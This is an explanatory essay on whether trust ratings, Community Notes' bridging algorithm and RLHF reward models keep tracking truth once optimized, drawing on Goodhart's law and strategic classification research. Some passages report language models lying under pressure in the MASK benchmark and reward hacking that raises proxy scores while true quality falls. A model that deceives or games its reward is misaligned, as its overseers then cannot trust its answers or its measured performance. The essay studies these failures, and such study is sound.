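# Can Trust and Truthfulness Survive Being Made Optimization Targets?

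## Trust, trustworthiness and truthfulness as things to be measured

Online platforms and AI developers use numerical scores as proxies for trust and truth, which nobody can measure directly. A platform may rank posts by how much readers trust the source, or by whether people of opposing politics find a post helpful. A developer may train a language model on people's approval of its answers, or on how often the answers are correct. Do these scores still track trustworthiness or truth once people and machines work to raise them?

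Community Notes, in which users of the social network X write and rate notes on misleading posts, is a current case. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that one AI program wrote 52% of the notes that X displayed to everyone in June 2026. The program's developers had tuned it to produce as many notes as possible that raters find helpful.

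That figure could mean that the program writes accurate notes or that it writes notes that raters like. Telling the two apart requires some definitions.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is the attitude of relying on someone or something, whether or not the reliance is deserved. Trustworthiness is the property of deserving that reliance by being competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. The *Trust* entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction.

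Philosophers disagree about what trust adds to mere reliance. The moral philosopher Annette Baier thought it was goodwill. *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will" and treats it as a three-place relation, in which A trusts B with some valued thing C. Immanuel Kant's neighbors, who used his regular habits as a clock, relied on him without trusting him. If he had slept in, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed. The political scientist Russell Hardin based trustworthiness on self-interest instead. He argued that a trustworthy person takes the other party's interests into account because he wants the relationship to continue. Hardin's critics imagine an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he likes to daydream about them. They consider him reliable but hardly trustworthy. Baier's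 critics object that people trust strangers without presuming any goodwill.

The dispute matters for measurement because scores are based on opinions and behavior, which are poor evidence of motive. A news source that checks its facts only to raise its score will look exactly like one that cares about its readers, until somebody finds an easier way to raise the score.

On a strict reading of Baier's account, no one can trust software, because it has no will, good or ill. Researchers who study automation use the word more loosely. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) describes trust as a user's willingness to be vulnerable to a system's actions under uncertainty. Only this looser sense fits ratings of websites and chatbots.

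Trust and trustworthiness can each exist without the other. The British philosopher Onora O'Neill supplies examples of all four combinations in two talks, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* and *What makes a Good Auditor?*

| | Trustworthy | Not trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Well-placed trust: customers rely on a shop that takes back socks without asking questions | Misplaced trust: investors hand their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff |
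| Not trusted | Misplaced mistrust: parents refuse the MMR vaccine and risk measles | Well-placed mistrust: nobody asks a forgetful friend to post a letter |

### Why more trust is the wrong aim

The sensible aim is to trust people who are trustworthy and no one else. O'Neill calls the aim of having more trust "stupid". Trust benefits the person who gives it only if the recipient deserves it, and Madoff's clients suffered from trusting too much. Deciding whom to trust requires judging whether a particular person is competent, honest and reliable in a particular respect. One might trust a teacher to teach children to read but not to drive the school minibus. An institution can't rebuild trust by its own efforts, because trust is for other people to give, though public debate often assumes that trust has declined and that institutions should rebuild it. An institution can only become trustworthy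 and offer usable evidence that it is, as the sock shop does by making itself vulnerable to its customers.

Surveys give little help in judging whom to trust. In a 2007 Ipsos MORI poll in the UK, 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said the same of journalists. O'Neill points out that such answers express attitudes to a whole profession, while a patient needs to know whether to trust a particular doctor. Trustworthiness is much harder to survey, because untrustworthy people must hide this for their schemes to work. Popularity does not establish trustworthiness either. O'Neill says that buyers "jolly well can" be wrong, in response to an advertiser's claim that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be.

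Her argument does not cover what philosophers call therapeutic trust, as when parents lend a teenager the car while half expecting trouble, hoping that being trusted will make the child more responsible. This kind of trust depends on a relationship in which the teenager cares what the parents think, and a platform has no such relationship with the thousands of strangers whose pages it ranks.

Average trust and well-placed trust can move in opposite directions. Suppose a platform lists ten news sources. Five get 90% of their claims right, the other five get 50% right, and users rate their trust in each from 0 to 100. Then all ten redesign their pages to look more authoritative, without changing their reporting.

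| | Ratings of the five reliable sources | Ratings of the five unreliable sources | Average of all ten | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80, 75, 70, 65, 60 | 50, 40, 30, 20, 10 | 50 | 25 of 25 |
| After | 85, 80, 75, 70, 65 | 90, 78, 72, 60, 50 | 72.5 | 15 of 25 |

The last column counts, among all possible pairs of one reliable and one unreliable source, those in which users rated the reliable source higher. Guessing would get about half the pairs right. Average trust has risen by 22.5 points, but users have lost most of their ability to tell the two groups apart. For a reader who believes any source rated 60 or higher, 10% of the claims she accepted before the redesign were false. After it, nine sources meet her threshold, four of them unreliable, and if all nine publish equally often, about 28% of the claims she accepts are false. Undoing the redesign would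 lower average trust but leave her better informed.

Researchers who study how people use AI have come to a similar view. According to *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), users in high-stakes settings are protected by recognizing when a system is reliable and adjusting their reliance to match, not by a shift in average trust. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a testbed for conversations with AI, expresses this idea as a gap $\Delta = H - M$, where $H$ estimates the person's trust and $M$ the machine's trustworthiness. A gap above a threshold $\tau$ counts as over-trust and a gap below $-\tau$ as under-trust. The weakness of this measure is that $M$ is only an estimate, so anyone who can inflate it can make over-trust disappear from the readings without making the machine any better.

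### Accuracy, honesty and truthfulness

Honesty was one of O'Neill's three marks of trustworthiness, and people who build AI systems often confuse it with being right. Accuracy is a match between beliefs and the world. Honesty, in the usual technical sense, is a match between statements and beliefs. Truthfulness is the practice of asserting only what is true or well supported, with confidence that matches the evidence. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, give simplified versions of all three as rules that hold for every statement $S$ (their word for "accurate" is "undeluded"):

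- Accurate: if the system believes $S$, then $S$ is true.
- Honest: if the system states $S$, then it believes $S$.
- Truthful: if the system states $S$, then $S$ is true.

A perfectly honest system is also truthful if its beliefs are perfectly accurate, but not if they are false. A system that never says anything is trivially honest and truthful, so developers must also want it to state truths when asked.

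Since nobody knows every truth, Evans and colleagues propose a practical standard of avoiding "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that were unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognized this. A claim that is probably true can still break the standard if it is worded with far more certainty than is warranted.

Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness to honesty as a target for two main reasons. First, outsiders can check a statement against the world, but checking it against the beliefs of an opaque program may be impossible, and it is not even clear which programs have beliefs. Second, if training rewards a false statement and also penalizes dishonesty, a system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood, which they call "strategic delusion".

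In *Honesty and Its Limits*, Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) answer that such worries come from too narrow a notion of honesty. They borrow a case from the linguists Coleman and Kay. John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she replies that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, and she believes it, but she had a date with him the night before. They count an act as honest towards someone insofar as it gives that person objective reasons to trust the agent to cooperate in whatever they are doing together. Mary's reply fails badly by this standard, though a test that checks statements one at a time would give it full marks. This account seems right, but it makes honesty much harder to score, because a judge would have to know what the listener needed.

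*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy and honesty separately in 30 language models, using some 1,500 factual propositions, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. Each model's consistent answer to neutral questions counted as its belief. Each model also answered a prompt that gave it a reason to say something false, and a statement that contradicted its belief counted as a lie. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but scored lower on honesty (−0.60). Those models are now old, and the best score on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard is about 96%. But that score is the share of answers that are not lies, which includes evasive answers and cases where the model has no clear belief, so a model that evaded every question would score 100%.

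### How a score orders content and trains a model

A ranking system scores each candidate item and puts the highest scores first. The score often comes from a statistical model trained on past behavior to predict a response, such as a click, a share or a "helpful" rating. A platform can combine predictions of several responses by weighting each one and adding the results. Miller and colleagues describe a similar method in the AI note writer on X. A small neural network uses a post's text, its engagement figures and its author's history to predict whether the post will receive a note that raters approve, and the program prioritizes posts with high predictions. Items at the top of a feed get most of the attention, so if a platform adds trust ratings to its ranking formula, those ratings become worth money to anyone who wants an audience.

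A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. The standard formula, given in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), puts the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a one-point lead 73%, and a two-point lead 88%. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving far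 from its starting point. Some newer methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the comparisons, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The preference formula has no term for truth, so if raters choose a fluent wrong answer over a hesitant right one, the wrong answer gets the higher reward.

### Three tests of survival

Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its link with the goal once it becomes a target, suggests that such scores will decay. Whether one has survived depends on the answers to three questions:

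1. Tracking: after people or a training process have worked to raise the score, do higher scores still go with more of the quality that the score was meant to measure?
2. Improvement: has that work raised the quality itself?
3. Justified reliance: do people still have good reason to rely on the score, or on whatever it recommends?

The redesign of the ten news sources fails every test. But suppose the five unreliable sources had hired fact-checkers instead, and now also got 90% of their claims right. The ratings would no longer track differences in reliability, because the unreliable sources would have improved to match the others. Ratings can also keep tracking reliability while nobody's reporting gets better, for example if sources spend heavily on winning over raters who ignore these efforts.

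Justified reliance needs the most care to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, which is placed in someone who is trustworthy. A careful reader fooled by an expert forgery has justified trust that is not well-grounded, so a few mistakes do not show that reliance was unjustified. A better sign is whether trust changes with trustworthiness. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) reports that automation research counts trust as warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it, and that experimenters typically test this by varying how trustworthy a system is and measuring how much people rely on it. If people rely on the system as heavily after it is made worse, something other than its quality was sustaining their trust.

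People also need evidence they can use. O'Neill observes that school league tables that count exam passes are easy to read, but they rest on the assumption that marks in every subject are equivalent, which many people doubt. Full institutional reports avoid that simplification, but they are so turgid that few parents could use them to choose a school.

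## Why a measure stops tracking its goal when it is optimized

A school that wants to climb a league table of exam passes can teach better, or it can steer weak pupils away from hard subjects. Its number goes up either way. The British economist Charles Goodhart described a similar problem in monetary policy in 1975, when he wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it to control something. The American psychologist Donald Campbell thought the harm would spread beyond the number. He argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Most people know the idea from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paraphrase: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

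None of these statements explains why a measure would fail, or how badly. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. These often occur together. Some only make a score less informative, while others can make outcomes worse than if nobody had used the score.

### Selecting for luck

Regressional Goodhart affects every imperfect measure. A high score can come from high quality or from a lucky error, so the items with the highest scores tend to have some of both. Bidders at auctions face the same problem, which economists call the winner's curse, because the highest bid usually comes from someone who overestimated the item's value.

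Suppose that readers rate how far they trust a large number of articles. Each article's score $M$ is the sum of its real reliability $G$ (the goal) and some noise $Z$, such as a flattering photograph or an unusually generous group of raters. Let $G$ and $Z$ be independent, and let each follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. How reliable is an article that scores 4? Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for such cases. When both means are zero, it reduces to

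$$E[G \mid M = m] = m \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)} = 4 \times \frac{1}{1+1} = 2.$$

We can also see this without the formula. Reliability and noise have the same distribution, so each contributes 2 of the 4 points on average. The expected reliability would be only 1 if the raters were noisier (a noise variance of 3), and 3 if they were more careful (a variance of 1/3).

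An article that scored 4 has an expected reliability of just 2, but that is still very good, since only about 2% of all articles are that reliable. As long as the noise is normal, a higher score always means a higher expected reliability, so a platform never lowers the expected reliability of what it shows by being more selective. But the score is worse at telling articles apart near the top. Its correlation with reliability is 0.71 across all the articles in this example, 0.38 among the top 10% and 0.30 among the top 1%. The score is therefore least informative for a feed that shows only the top 1%.

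All of this depends on extreme errors being very rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, they are much more common than under a bell curve. For example, suppose that one article in 1,000, regardless of its reliability, gets a promotion campaign that adds 10 points to its score. An article that scores 4 almost certainly had no campaign, and its expected reliability is still 2. But an article without a campaign almost never scores 10, so one with that score was almost certainly promoted, and its expected reliability is 0, the average for all articles. A reader would do better to pick the article that scored 4. If only articles of below-average reliability buy campaigns, the expected reliability at a score of 10 drops to about −0.6.

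Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this result. If the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected goal value of items above a cut-off falls back to the overall average as the cut-off rises. If the error has a light tail and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal value grows without limit. When the goal has the heavier tail, optimization stays useful, a case *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls benign.

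*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives a rough guide to how closely a measure must correlate with its goal when its errors are heavy-tailed. Even at a correlation of 0.99, picking fewer than the top 14% of candidates can be counterproductive. Picking the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995, which is far higher than any rating of trust or truth achieves.

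It is not yet known whether real scores have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. When one of them scored 16,000 short texts written by a chatbot, the scores roughly followed a bell curve. This suggests light-tailed errors, but the evidence is indirect because it measures scores rather than errors. Heavy tails are a greater concern for platforms, because recommendations change what users want, which changes the next recommendations. El-Mhamdi and Hoang argue that this feedback may produce heavy tails that tests on a fixed dataset would miss. Many of these results also assume that errors are unrelated to the goal, which is rarely true. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped that assumption and found that the kind of effect stayed the same when both the goal and the error are light-tailed. They also constructed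 a case with a light-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed error in which optimization does harm.

### How the relationship itself can break

Noise does not change the underlying relationship between score and goal, but in the other three mechanisms, optimization either changes that relationship or reaches cases where it never held.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches values so unusual that the old pattern no longer applies. Among ordinary news reports, those that name more sources might contain fewer errors. But if a platform ranks reports by the number of people they name, the top report may be one that reproduces a petition with 600 names. Manheim and Garrabrant divide such failures into those where the pattern was always more complicated than the measure reflected, though the simplification did no harm within the usual range, and those where the world really is different at the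 extremes. A reward model can fail in this way with length. If longer answers were better in all its training examples, it will keep scoring longer answers higher well past the point where the extra length helps.

In causal Goodhart, the people in charge of a measure break the relationship between the measure and the goal by their own actions. Suppose that news sites with a corrections page make fewer errors, because careful editors both check their facts and admit their mistakes. A platform notices this and adds a corrections page to every site it hosts. The correlation was real and nobody has cheated, but the page no longer distinguishes careful sites from careless ones. No site has become more accurate either, because the accuracy came from careful editing, which the platform did not change.

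Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with aims of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant connect Campbell's law with people who know in advance which measure the authorities will use and act on that knowledge. If a platform gives more weight to accounts with a long, clean record, a seller of worthless supplements can buy some of those accounts. In other cases, the incentive produces more of what it was meant to reduce. British authorities in colonial India reportedly offered a reward for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. A platform that paid users for every false post they reported would give them a reason to write false posts themselves. Coordinated raters can also game Community Notes.

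Opponents are more dangerous than noise because they look for errors on purpose and can use any of the other mechanisms to exploit them. In the promoted-articles example, campaigns promoted good and bad articles alike until bad publishers started buying campaigns. A test of the score before its launch would have found no campaigns. So a high correlation between a trust score and real reliability is weak evidence about what will happen once somebody has a reason to raise the score, if it was measured when nobody did.

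### Gaming and improvement

GreaterWrong's *Goodhart's Law* page retells a Soviet story about a factory that was graded on the number of shoes it produced and began making large numbers of tiny ones. The same grade might have led a different factory to repair its machines. Computer scientists in the field of strategic classification have tried to work out when a score leads people to improve their work and when it leads them to raise the score without improving it.

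Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model the problem as a game between two players. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting candidates. Contestant sees the rule and may then change his features, at a cost. Their example draws on research showing that children do better at school if their parents own many books. If a school used this fact in admissions, parents could fill an attic with books nobody reads. In the model, acceptance counts as +1 and rejection as −1, so a rejected candidate will change his features to be accepted if the cost is less than 2.

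Jury, here the school, can respond by raising its threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that children from homes with more than 100 books really do better, and that each extra book costs 0.02. If the school asks for 101 books, a family with two books can buy the other 99 for 1.98, and the rule becomes nearly useless. If it asks for 200, only families that started with more than 100 books will find it worth buying the rest, so the school again accepts exactly the right children. Hardt and colleagues proved that Jury can learn nearly optimal rules efficiently for a broad class of cost functions, but that the problem is computationally intractable for cost functions in general. On data about spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming. They also considered keeping the rule secret, but advised against relying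 on secrecy because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from the decisions.

However, raising the bar also burdens families that deserved their places all along. A family with 101 books must now buy 99 more to keep its place. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) shows that when an institution makes its rule harder to game, it also widens the gap in how hard it is for advantaged and disadvantaged groups to pass. A small, honest news site might suffer in the same way if a platform asked for ever more elaborate proof of reliability.

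Hardt and colleagues treated every change a candidate makes as gaming. But some of the effort people put into raising a score also raises the quality behind it, as when a candidate reads books instead of just buying them. Which kind of effort people choose depends largely on what each costs. For example, a news site might have $20,000 to spend on its trust rating, and 20% of its claims might be false. It can hire fact-checkers, at $5,000 for each point on the rating, and each point gained this way also lowers the share of false claims by one percentage point. Or it can adopt a more authoritative style, which doesn't affect accuracy.

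| | Cost of a point through fact-checking | Cost of a point through style | What the site buys | False claims afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters glance at the page | $5,000 | $1,000 | 20 points of style | 20% |
| Raters check claims against their sources | $5,000 | $8,000 | 4 points of fact-checking | 16% |

The site gains five times as many points in the first case but improves only in the second. Before anyone tried to raise the rating, its correlation with accuracy could have been the same under either method. The outcome depends on whether it takes less effort to gain a point through style or through accuracy.

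A score that combines several measures can still reward real work even when gaming raises each measure faster, as Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) showed in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* Suppose a teacher grades a class on a test and on homework. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark. An hour of cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test mark only, and an hour of copying homework answers adds 3 points to the homework mark only. If the two marks count equally, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the final grade and an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5, so a student who wants a high grade will study. If points rise in proportion to hours, this works as long as neither mark counts for more than two thirds of the grade.

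Whether a scoring rule can encourage honest effort depends on whether dishonest effort can earn the same score in less time. Suppose a student could replace an hour of studying with 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying and get the same marks. That takes 80 minutes, so it isn't worth doing. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour instead of 3, the replacement would take only 48 minutes, and no weighting of the marks could make the student study. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that if any rule that rewards higher marks can produce the desired effort, a simple weighted sum can too. They suggest that a review site could apply this by ranking restaurants on both reviews and visits. An owner can buy fake reviews or pay people to check in, but better food improves both numbers. The same reasoning supports judging news sources on a combination of measures that honest work raises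 together but that publishers must fake separately.

Their model assumes that people know the rule and respond to it perfectly. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends this work to people who do not fully understand the rule or what causes what. Publishers are normally in this position when a platform keeps its formula secret.

The designer of a scoring rule also has to know which responses to it raise true quality and which raise only the score. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) calls the first kind improvement and the second gaming. In the paper's example, an employer prefers programmers with many contributions to open-source software. If contributing makes people better programmers, the preference encourages improvement. If good programmers merely tend to contribute more, it encourages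 applicants to add contributions without gaining any skill. Data on past applicants could look the same either way. The paper proves that designing a rule that produces improvement is at least as hard as discovering the causes of quality, so a designer who succeeds must have acquired causal knowledge.

Miller, Milli and Hardt also constructed a case in which a rule uses only an effect of quality and still produces improvement, because people find it easier to change the effect together with its cause than to change the effect alone. A reader's trust is at best an effect of a source's reliability, so a trust rating can reward reliability if being reliable is the easiest way to win trust. That depends on how closely raters examine the source, as with the two kinds of raters in the table.

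### Reward models under pressure

An AI model in training responds to a score at once and researchers can record every step, whereas human publishers respond slowly and rarely reveal what they spend on their scores. In 2022, Gao and colleagues, all at OpenAI, used AI models to measure how a score diverges from its goal as optimization pressure increases. Their models belonged to the GPT-3 family and are now long outdated, but most later research on the subject starts from their design.

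Human judgments were too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its scores the "gold" reward. This model compared pairs of answers and marked the better one in each. The researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to serve as proxies. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and checked the results against the gold reward. They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected.

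The proxy's score kept rising under both methods. The gold reward rose with it at first, then levelled off and fell. Gao and colleagues plotted it against the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave at the start. With $d$ as the square root of this divergence, two simple formulas fitted the curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

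Here $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ the damage that builds up later. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, the peak would come at $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per question, and its predictions still held for up to 60,000.

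Larger proxies and more training comparisons both led to better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger language model did not exploit the proxy more than a smaller one did, though the experiment compared only two sizes.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the language model drifted towards kinds of answers absent from the proxy's training data. Normal noise can't explain the fall, because under normal noise a higher score always means a higher expected goal value. They did not expect adversarial effects from models as weak as theirs, and warned that their formulas might not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating a proxy. A limit that matters more for truth is that the gold reward was itself a prediction of what people prefer, so even an answer at the top of the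 curve could be false.

Later research shows that the pattern is common but not universal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train no separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, goes too far in treating such results as proof of Goodhart's law. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four possible outcomes for true quality as optimization increases: it can improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple case of a faulty proxy that does no harm. A proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount still picks the best one. Errors do harm when they favor some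 kinds of answers over others.

A measure can stop tracking its goal even when answers are plainly right or wrong. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tested best-of-$n$ sampling on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When an ordinary reward model chose the answers, the share that were correct rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew. A more cautious scoring method avoided the fall. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained with a proxy that rewarded surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 scored answers, the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward hovered around zero, without even an early gain. In the second half of training, the proxy reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. Training had shifted every surface feature in the intended direction, as far as the limit on length allowed, without improving the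 reasoning.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether fresh human judgments would solve the problem. It simulated four rounds of training, again with a larger reward model in place of people. Each round used new comparisons of the language model's latest answers to retrain the proxy. The proxies became harder to exploit, most of all when each was trained on the comparisons from every round so far. But for most methods the gains tailed off after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Gao and colleagues had predicted similar diminishing returns. In their formula, splitting the same amount of optimization into $k$ rounds brings a benefit proportional to $\log k$, so each extra round helps less than the one before.

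More data helps slowly too. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much real improvement a given number of comparisons can support. They derived a limit that grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)},$$

where $M$ is now the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, moving the model further brings no more real improvement, because the data contain no more information about which answers are better. They tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of $\log M$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward when the labels were free of noise. Plain $\log M$ did almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth, but faster-growing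 alternatives fitted much worse. If the formula is right, and leaving its constants aside, 500 times as many comparisons raise the best achievable gain by only about 40%.

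## How ranking by cross-partisan agreement works

Bridging means ranking items by approval from people who usually disagree. A post that insults one political party may win thousands of approving votes, but nearly all will come from supporters of the other party. A bridging system gives such a post a low score however popular it is, and a post with fewer approving votes can score higher if they come from supporters of both parties.

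*Bridging-Based Ranking* (Ovadya, 2022) proposed the idea as a replacement for engagement-based ranking, which favors whatever will make a user click, comment or stay longest. People evolved to notice threats, so engagement-based ranking gives extra attention to sensational and divisive posts. Politicians, journalists and anyone else who needs an audience then have a reason to produce more of them. Switching from one measure of engagement to another changes what people make without removing that incentive. In 2012, for example, YouTube changed its main target from views to watch time, which encouraged longer videos.

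Ovadya thought two other popular reforms fell short. A chronological feed rewards whoever posts most often, and letting users choose their own ranking system would still reward people who seek to divide. He acknowledged that researchers disagree about how far recommendation systems cause division, partly because platforms release so little data. Bridging also assumes that drawing attention to items that cross existing divides can reduce unproductive conflict and promote cooperation, according to a summary of later work by Ovadya and Luke Thorburn in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026).

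Community Notes uses bridging for a narrower job than Ovadya had in mind. The algorithm determines whether a note appears under a post, and the feed can still rank posts by engagement.

### From counting votes to modeling them

A small team at Twitter (now X) had the idea for Community Notes in late 2019. In Baxter, Coleman and colleagues' *The Making of Community Notes*, team members recall three problems with relying on company staff or professional fact-checkers. Checking a claim often took days, only a few claims could be checked, and many users did not want a technology or media company to decide what was misleading. The pilot, Birdwatch, opened in January 2021 with 500 contributors and showed their notes only on a separate website. A note counted as valid if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful".

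A rule like this favors whichever camp casts more votes. If 21 people from one camp approve of a note and four from the other reject it, the note has exactly 84% approval and passes. The team also planned to publish its code and data, so anyone trying to push a note through would know how many votes it needed. The engineers spent a long time trying variants of PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages by the links between them, before a bridging algorithm did best in their tests.

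*Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) compared the new algorithm with the 84% rule in a survey of 7,387 Twitter users in December 2021. Republicans rated the notes the algorithm selected about 10 percentage points more helpful than those from the baseline methods, and Democrats rated them about three points more helpful. Users who saw one of these notes were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than users who saw the post alone. For notes that passed the 84% rule, the reduction was 22%.

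The researchers had used the same survey to choose among several algorithms, so the winning algorithm's 41% effect may be partly due to luck. A second survey in April 2022 found an effect of 26%. That survey also included notes that scored too low for public display, which could explain part of the drop.

### The algorithm step by step

Contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the algorithm records as 1, 0.5 or 0. It then tries to predict every rating from a few numbers. For a rater $u$ and a note $n$, the prediction is

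$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

- $\mu$ is the general tendency of raters to find notes helpful.
- $i_u$ is the generosity of this rater compared with others.
- $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the viewpoint factors of the rater and the note. If they have the same sign, their product is positive and the predicted rating goes up. If they have opposite signs, it goes down.
- $i_n$ is the note intercept, the part of the note's support that shared viewpoint and rater generosity do not explain. It serves as the note's helpfulness score.

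If $\mu = 0.17$ and a note has $i_n = 0.2$ and $f_n = 0.6$, the model predicts $0.17 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.67$ for a rater of average generosity with a viewpoint factor of +0.5. For an equally generous rater at −0.5, it predicts 0.07.

The algorithm infers contributors' viewpoints entirely from their past ratings, without being given data on how they vote, and uses the single axis that best explains those ratings. This axis is often roughly political, but it need not be. The *Community Notes Policy Advisory Opinion* of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content, includes an example from an expert who advised the Board. In a country with a clear divide between liberals and conservatives, contributors might still rate notes according to whether the post supports a particular soccer star, and the algorithm would then look for agreement between his fans and everyone else. Wojcik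 and colleagues kept to one axis because adding a second reduced the typical prediction error on new ratings only from 0.076 to 0.073.

The algorithm chooses all these numbers together, by looking for the values that minimize

$$\sum (r_{un} - \hat{r}_{un})^2 + \lambda_i\Big(\mu^2 + \sum i_u^2 + \sum i_n^2\Big) + \lambda_f\Big(\sum f_u^2 + \sum f_n^2\Big).$$

The first sum measures how wrong the predictions are. The other terms are penalties that keep the intercepts and viewpoint factors small unless larger values improve the predictions enough to offset the penalty. Before any scaling, $\lambda_i$ is 0.15 and $\lambda_f$ is 0.03, so the penalty on an intercept is five times the penalty on a viewpoint factor of the same size.

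The algorithm favors notes that both camps like mainly because of this difference in penalties. When only one camp likes a note, the algorithm can fit the ratings with a small penalty by assigning the note that camp's viewpoint. If both camps like it, a strong viewpoint factor would wrongly predict that one of them dislikes the note, so the algorithm has to raise the note's intercept to fit the ratings. Wojcik and colleagues wanted a strict test because they thought that displaying bad notes would do more damage than missing good ones.

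A note reaches Helpful status and becomes visible to everyone if $i_n$ is at least 0.40 and $f_n$ lies between −0.5 and +0.5. It must also meet other conditions, such as a minimum surplus of helpful over unhelpful ratings. In the 2022 version, a note with an intercept $i_n$ of −0.08 or less received the status "not helpful", and every note in between stayed at "needs more ratings".

That version ran the calculation twice. After the first run, it dropped raters whose early ratings had matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time, or who had written too many poor notes. This removed about half of all raters. It kept careless raters from influencing the result, but it could also exclude careful raters who often dissented. X now repeats the calculation every hour, for about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters. A note can gain or lose Helpful status for two weeks after it is written,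 and then the status locks.

### A worked example

Suppose ten raters of average generosity ($i_u = 0$) all find a note helpful, $\mu$ is again 0.17, and the raters' earlier ratings have fixed their viewpoint factors. Each rating is then 0.83 higher than the model would predict with no information about the note.

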